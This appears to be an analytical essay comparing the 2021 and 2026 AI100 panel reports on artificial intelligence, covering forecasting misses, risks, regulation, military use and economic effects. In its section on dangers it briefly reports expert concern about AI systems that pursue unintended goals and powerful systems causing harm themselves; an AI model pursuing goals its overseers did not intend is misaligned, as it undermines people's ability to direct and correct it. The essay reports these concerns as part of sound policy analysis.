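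In August 2021 a large group of Stanford researchers drew bolder conclusions from the same evidence in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021). They argued that AI was undergoing a "paradigm shift" towards models that learn from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, and that scale was producing new abilities. They also warned that nobody properly understood how these models worked or when they would fail. Russ Altman, Erik Brynjolfsson and Percy Liang co-wrote the paper and also sat on the Standing Committee, which commented on the panel's drafts. The panel cites employment figures that it retrieved on 26 August, so it was still working on its text late that month, when the idea was available to it from people it knew.

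Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, went much further in *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), a blog post from the same month that describes a possible future year by year. For 2022 he described companies fine-tuning large models into chatbots that were fun to talk to but erratic, and for 2026 the arrival of AI assistants. This was one person's story, and a reader in 2021 had no particular reason to trust it over a panel of 17 experts. But it shows that someone who knew about GPT-3 could predict something like ChatGPT by assuming that existing trends would continue.

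Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, took a more systematic approach and paid professional forecasters to predict scores on AI tests. His August 2021 post, *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting*, included their predictions for a set of competition mathematics problems. The best system at the time scored about 7%, and the forecasters expected about 13% by mid-2022 and 52% by 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that they expected so much progress, but a Google model reached 50% by mid-2022.

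Even forecasters who seemed bold greatly underestimated the pace of AI progress, so it would be unfair to fault the panel for missing it. Such underestimates have remained common. Todd found that superforecasters, AI experts and the general public had all expected too little progress over the previous 18 months. But SQ12 pointed away from rapid gains from larger, more general models, while all three of the August 2021 texts pointed towards them.

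The panel could be defended on the grounds that its job was to assess AI, not to forecast it, which works well for SQ2 and the list of open challenges in SQ3 because both describe the state of the field. The defence works less well elsewhere. AI100 says in its description of the project that each panel "envisions the potential advances that lie ahead". The committee also asked about "prospects" in SQ5 and "the long run" in SQ12, and answering either question requires looking beyond the present. In its annotations on the 2016 report, the second panel conceded that both reports "attempt to extrapolate on future impacts".

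Toby Walsh served on both the 2021 and 2026 panels, and the 2026 panel acknowledged that few people had predicted where AI would be by now. That is true, and it excuses much of what the 2021 report got wrong, but not quite its answer to SQ12. The 2021 panel could have presented the power law there alongside the six limits it listed, and let readers judge how much longer deep learning would keep advancing.

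## How the 2026 panel answered the same questions

AI100 published its third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, on 10 November 2026. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, chaired a panel of 12, five fewer than in 2021. The panel answered the 12 standing questions again and covered two new topics, geopolitics and scaling. According to Smith, it also compared developments since 2021 with the previous panel's assessments.

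This reuse of the questions is the clearest direct influence the 2021 report has had. The 2021 questions determined much of what 12 researchers wrote about five years later, whereas a citation may show only that someone knew the report existed. Stone had told GeekWire that the 2021 report was "critical to this longitudinal aspect of AI100" because of its close links with the first one. But the influence stayed within the AI100 project, and much of the credit belongs to the Standing Committee, which set the questions, rather than to Littman's panel.

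Toby Walsh sat on the 2021 and 2026 panels, as Julie Shah had in 2016 and 2021. At least half of the 2026 panel was new to AI100's reports, including Wooldridge and Peter Norvig, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Evolved, Entered the Mainstream* (Winter, 2026) names three members who work in Germany. With Wooldridge in Britain and Walsh in Australia, at least five of the 12 members worked outside the United States, compared with five of 17 in 2021.

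Although both panels answered the same questions, the change of authors makes their answers harder to compare. If the 2026 panel worried more about a danger than the 2021 panel did, the danger may have grown, or AI100 may have recruited people who were already more worried about it.

| Subject | 2021 panel | 2026 panel |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing dangers | Techno-solutionism, bias, disinformation, and too much faith in statistical predictions | Cybersecurity, untrustworthy images and recordings, and risks once seen as science fiction |
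| Government action | Few countries had rules specifically for AI; governments needed to invest time and resources | Governance is fragmented and increasingly framed as national security |
| Military AI | A case study in what governments should regulate | A transformative force in active conflicts |
| Economic effects | "Comparatively small" so far | "Not yet paying its way", despite record investment |

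### Dangers

The 2021 panel worried mostly about people trusting AI too much. Techno-solutionism, biased decisions that look objective, and crime predictions that courts treat as near certainties all involve systems that work less well than their users believe. Disinformation was the main exception, since it is more effective when the AI is good at writing or making pictures.

More of the danger the 2026 panel described came from AI's capabilities. The panel identified cybersecurity as a major area of risk, both because people can abuse AI and because powerful systems might themselves cause harm. AI systems have already found serious security flaws in code, according to Constantin, who covered the report for the technology site The Next Web. This ability can help protect a system or break into it, depending on who finds the flaw first. None of the four headings in the 2021 answer on dangers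 covered this risk.

Of the 12 takeaways Smith lists, the closest to a correction of the 2021 panel is that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". In 2021 Sonenberg and Walsh reported that the panel thought worries about superintelligent machines were premature. The two statements are compatible, because a worry can be premature in one year and reasonable five years later. But the 2021 panel gave readers little help in recognising when such worries had become reasonable. It could have named warning signs for the 2026 panel to check, such as an AI system finding security flaws that experts had missed.

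The 2026 panel wrote that existing ethical concerns "require ever more attention", and its finding on fake media is more serious than anything the 2021 panel reported about disinformation. For about a century, people could usually treat a photograph or recording as good evidence that something had happened. The panel thinks AI has ended that assumption. True recordings are affected too, since anyone caught on video can now say that the video is fake.

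Surveys of experts also mix old and new concerns. *AI and the Future of National Security*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, draws on responses collected between April and July 2026. Respondents ranked deliberate misuse by adversaries as the greatest AI threat to American national security, with 72% putting it in their top three, and ranked automated disinformation second. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* draws on 272 experts and includes both familiar risks, such as discrimination and fraud, and emerging ones, such as cyberattacks and AI systems that pursue unintended goals. The 2021 list therefore seems correct but incomplete.

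### Governments and military AI

When the 2021 panel wrote about government, few countries had adopted rules specifically for AI, and the European Union had only just proposed its AI Act. The panel worried that governments make rules slowly and then find them hard to change, while the technology moves quickly. It wanted governments to experiment more and to put sustained effort into the subject.

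By 2026 governments were much more active on AI, but the panel found AI governance fragmented, with "little international consensus among states on its direction". Governments had different ideas of what the problem was. This year's AI Index from Stanford HAI gives examples. In 2025 the first measures of the EU's AI Act took effect, an American executive order rescinded earlier AI directives and aimed to remove regulatory barriers, and Britain announced plans to criminalise AI tools made to generate child sexual abuse imagery.

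The 2021 panel's call for investment can also be roughly compared with spending figures. According to the AI Index, the American government spent about $20.4 billion on AI-related contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024. Private investment in the United States came to $285.9 billion in 2025 alone, 14 times as much. The comparison shows how much smaller the government's role as a funder has become, but it doesn't directly measure regulation, because a contract to buy AI software doesn't make an agency better at overseeing it.

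Both panels thought the public should have more influence over AI. The 2021 panel wanted people to help design the systems that affect them. The 2026 panel concluded that the public "had little say" while AI was reshaping billions of lives. The following week, some of its members returned to the theme in the *Financial Times*. According to Stanford HAI, their article, *The Dangers Of AI 'Handoverism'*, argues that deploying AI is a collective choice. Voters have had a more direct say over AI data centres, which Constantin reports Americans rejected in 40 of 41 ballot measures in the November 2026 elections. These votes don't give the public control over how companies train or use the models inside the data centres.

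The panels' language changed most on military AI. The 2021 panel discussed it in terms of lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. The 2026 panel says military AI has gone from "a hypothetical point of speculation" to a transformative force in active conflicts.

This exaggerates how hypothetical military AI was in 2021. That March, a UN panel of experts reported that a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, had been used in Libya. The panel described it as a lethal autonomous weapon, though it was unclear whether the drone had attacked anyone without human control. Armed forces have since changed how much they use AI, and for what. Stanford HAI's one-line summary of the 2026 report, reproduced in its *AI’s Future Is Still a Choice*, lists battlefield targeting first among the report's subjects.

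AI can help choose targets without being an autonomous weapon. If software recommends a target and an officer approves it, a person has made the decision, and a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not apply. But the officer may have had little time to check the recommendation or little reason to doubt it. The 2021 panel described almost exactly this problem, but only in its discussion of courts. Including it in the case study on weapons would have been useful.

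### Economic effects

When the 2021 panel said that AI's economic significance had been "comparatively small", it meant small compared with what people had expected of AI and with other forces in the economy, including globalisation, the business cycle and the pandemic.

The second comparison still supports the 2021 panel's view in 2026, even after an enormous AI investment boom. According to Constantin, the 2026 panel found that AI's economic impact does not show up in macroeconomic data. The pandemic's impact did, as American GDP fell by roughly 2% in 2020. AI's effect was presumably even smaller in 2021, before the boom.

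Heavy investment does not always raise GDP by much, because some of the money may be spent on imports. GDP measures what a country produces, so when an American company buys a processor made in Taiwan, statisticians add the purchase as investment and subtract it as an import. The purchase itself leaves GDP unchanged.

The 2026 panel says that AI investment is "propping up parts of the U.S. economy", but also that AI's impact does not show up in the macroeconomic data. These findings seem to conflict, probably because building AI and using it affect the figures differently. According to the Richmond Fed, a regional branch of America's central bank, researchers at the St. Louis Fed divide AI's contribution to growth into computing equipment, software, research and development, and data centre construction. All four measure what companies spend on AI, not whether an accountant or a programmer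 who uses it gets more done. Constantin reports that the panel did not find AI's impact in companies' returns either.

The 2021 panel was judging the size of AI's effects when it wrote "comparatively small", while the 2026 panel was judging them against their cost when it wrote "AI is not yet paying its way". AI could have become many times more useful since 2021 and still not pay its way, because the cost has risen so much. Stanford HAI found that global corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025. Investors clearly expect the returns to come, and the 2026 panel calculates that Nvidia, which makes most of the leading AI chips, accounted for more than 15% of that year's gains in the American stock market. Reading the two answers as a trend could obscure the growth in both benefits and spending.

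Some of the benefits also go to people whose gains appear in neither GDP nor company profits. The AI Index estimates that the American consumer surplus from generative AI had reached $172 billion a year by early 2026, equivalent to about half a percent of GDP. Consumer surplus is the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it, which can be large when the product is free. It is hard to measure, but the estimate suggests that AI can be worth a good deal to its users before it pays its investors back. Etzioni made a related point in 2021, arguing that AI's value was hidden inside other products.

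Economists disagree about whether larger gains will follow. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, argued in 2024 that very large macroeconomic gains were unlikely from the tasks AI models were then meant to perform. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford sees the potential for "massive productivity gains", and told a Stanford HAI conference in November 2026 that he had "never seen such a gap" between what a technology could do and what people were doing with it. If he is right, most of the benefits are delayed because companies need time to reorganise their work. Acemoglu's argument is somewhat dated, since models can now do many more tasks than in 2024, but the macroeconomic data have not yet disproved it.

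The 2021 judgement described the economy of the time correctly, and the panel did not say that the effects would stay small. Its annotators' view that fears of widespread disruption to the labour market were premature will not hold for as long. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that disruption to the workforce has "moved from prediction to reality" and is affecting young workers first. Such a change can greatly affect people starting their careers while barely changing the national averages.

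### Whether five years is too long

The 2026 panel admitted that few people had foreseen where AI would be by then, and it expected the next five years to be just as surprising if the pace continued. It therefore warned that its own report "will be out of date by the time you read it".

If so, a reader who consults the report in 2030 will be much worse off. This already happened with the 2021 report, which was written before most people had heard of language models but remained the most recent AI100 panel report for four years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Someone who consulted it in 2024 would have read that the dominance of deep learning might be ending. AI100's leaders partly filled the gap that year with their article on ten priorities, but they did not answer the standing questions again.

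Other projects publish more often than AI100. The AI Index, which Stanford calls the field's "most comprehensive annual snapshot", is now in its ninth edition. Its statistics can show that investment has doubled, but not whether governments are doing enough about it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026), which covers the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, is a closer rival. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to its advisory panel. Walsh's comparison of AI100 with the IPCC fits this report better than it fits AI100. Even an annual schedule was too slow for the report. Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026), a blog post about the United States' refusal to back it, says that two interim updates came out between the January 2025 and February 2026 editions.

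There is still a good case for the five-year cycle. Each panel takes about a year to write its report, so AI100 would have to write continuously to publish annually, and it would largely duplicate work that others already do. The answers to some standing questions, such as how well scientists understand human intelligence, also change slowly.

A longer interval is also fairer to some predictions. The State of AI Report, an investor's annual survey of the field, makes forecasts for the coming year and then grades them. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. A year later it marked this as a miss, but the prediction later came true. The survey acknowledges that "a one-year clock punishes calls that are early" but defends the practice because a forecast without a deadline can never be wrong.

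That defence points to a weakness in AI100's approach. Waiting five years helps only if a panel has made predictions that the next one can check, and many of the 2021 panel's statements had no date. Its own prediction about neurosymbolic AI and the one it cited from Rodney Brooks, about how slowly driverless taxis would spread, are more useful because they did have dates. The panel due in 2031 will be able to judge both.

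AI100 could keep the five-year cycle and publish a short update halfway through on the questions whose answers go out of date fastest, particularly those on advances, dangers and government. An update in early 2024 could have covered ChatGPT and corrected the answer on deep learning almost three years before the next panel reported.
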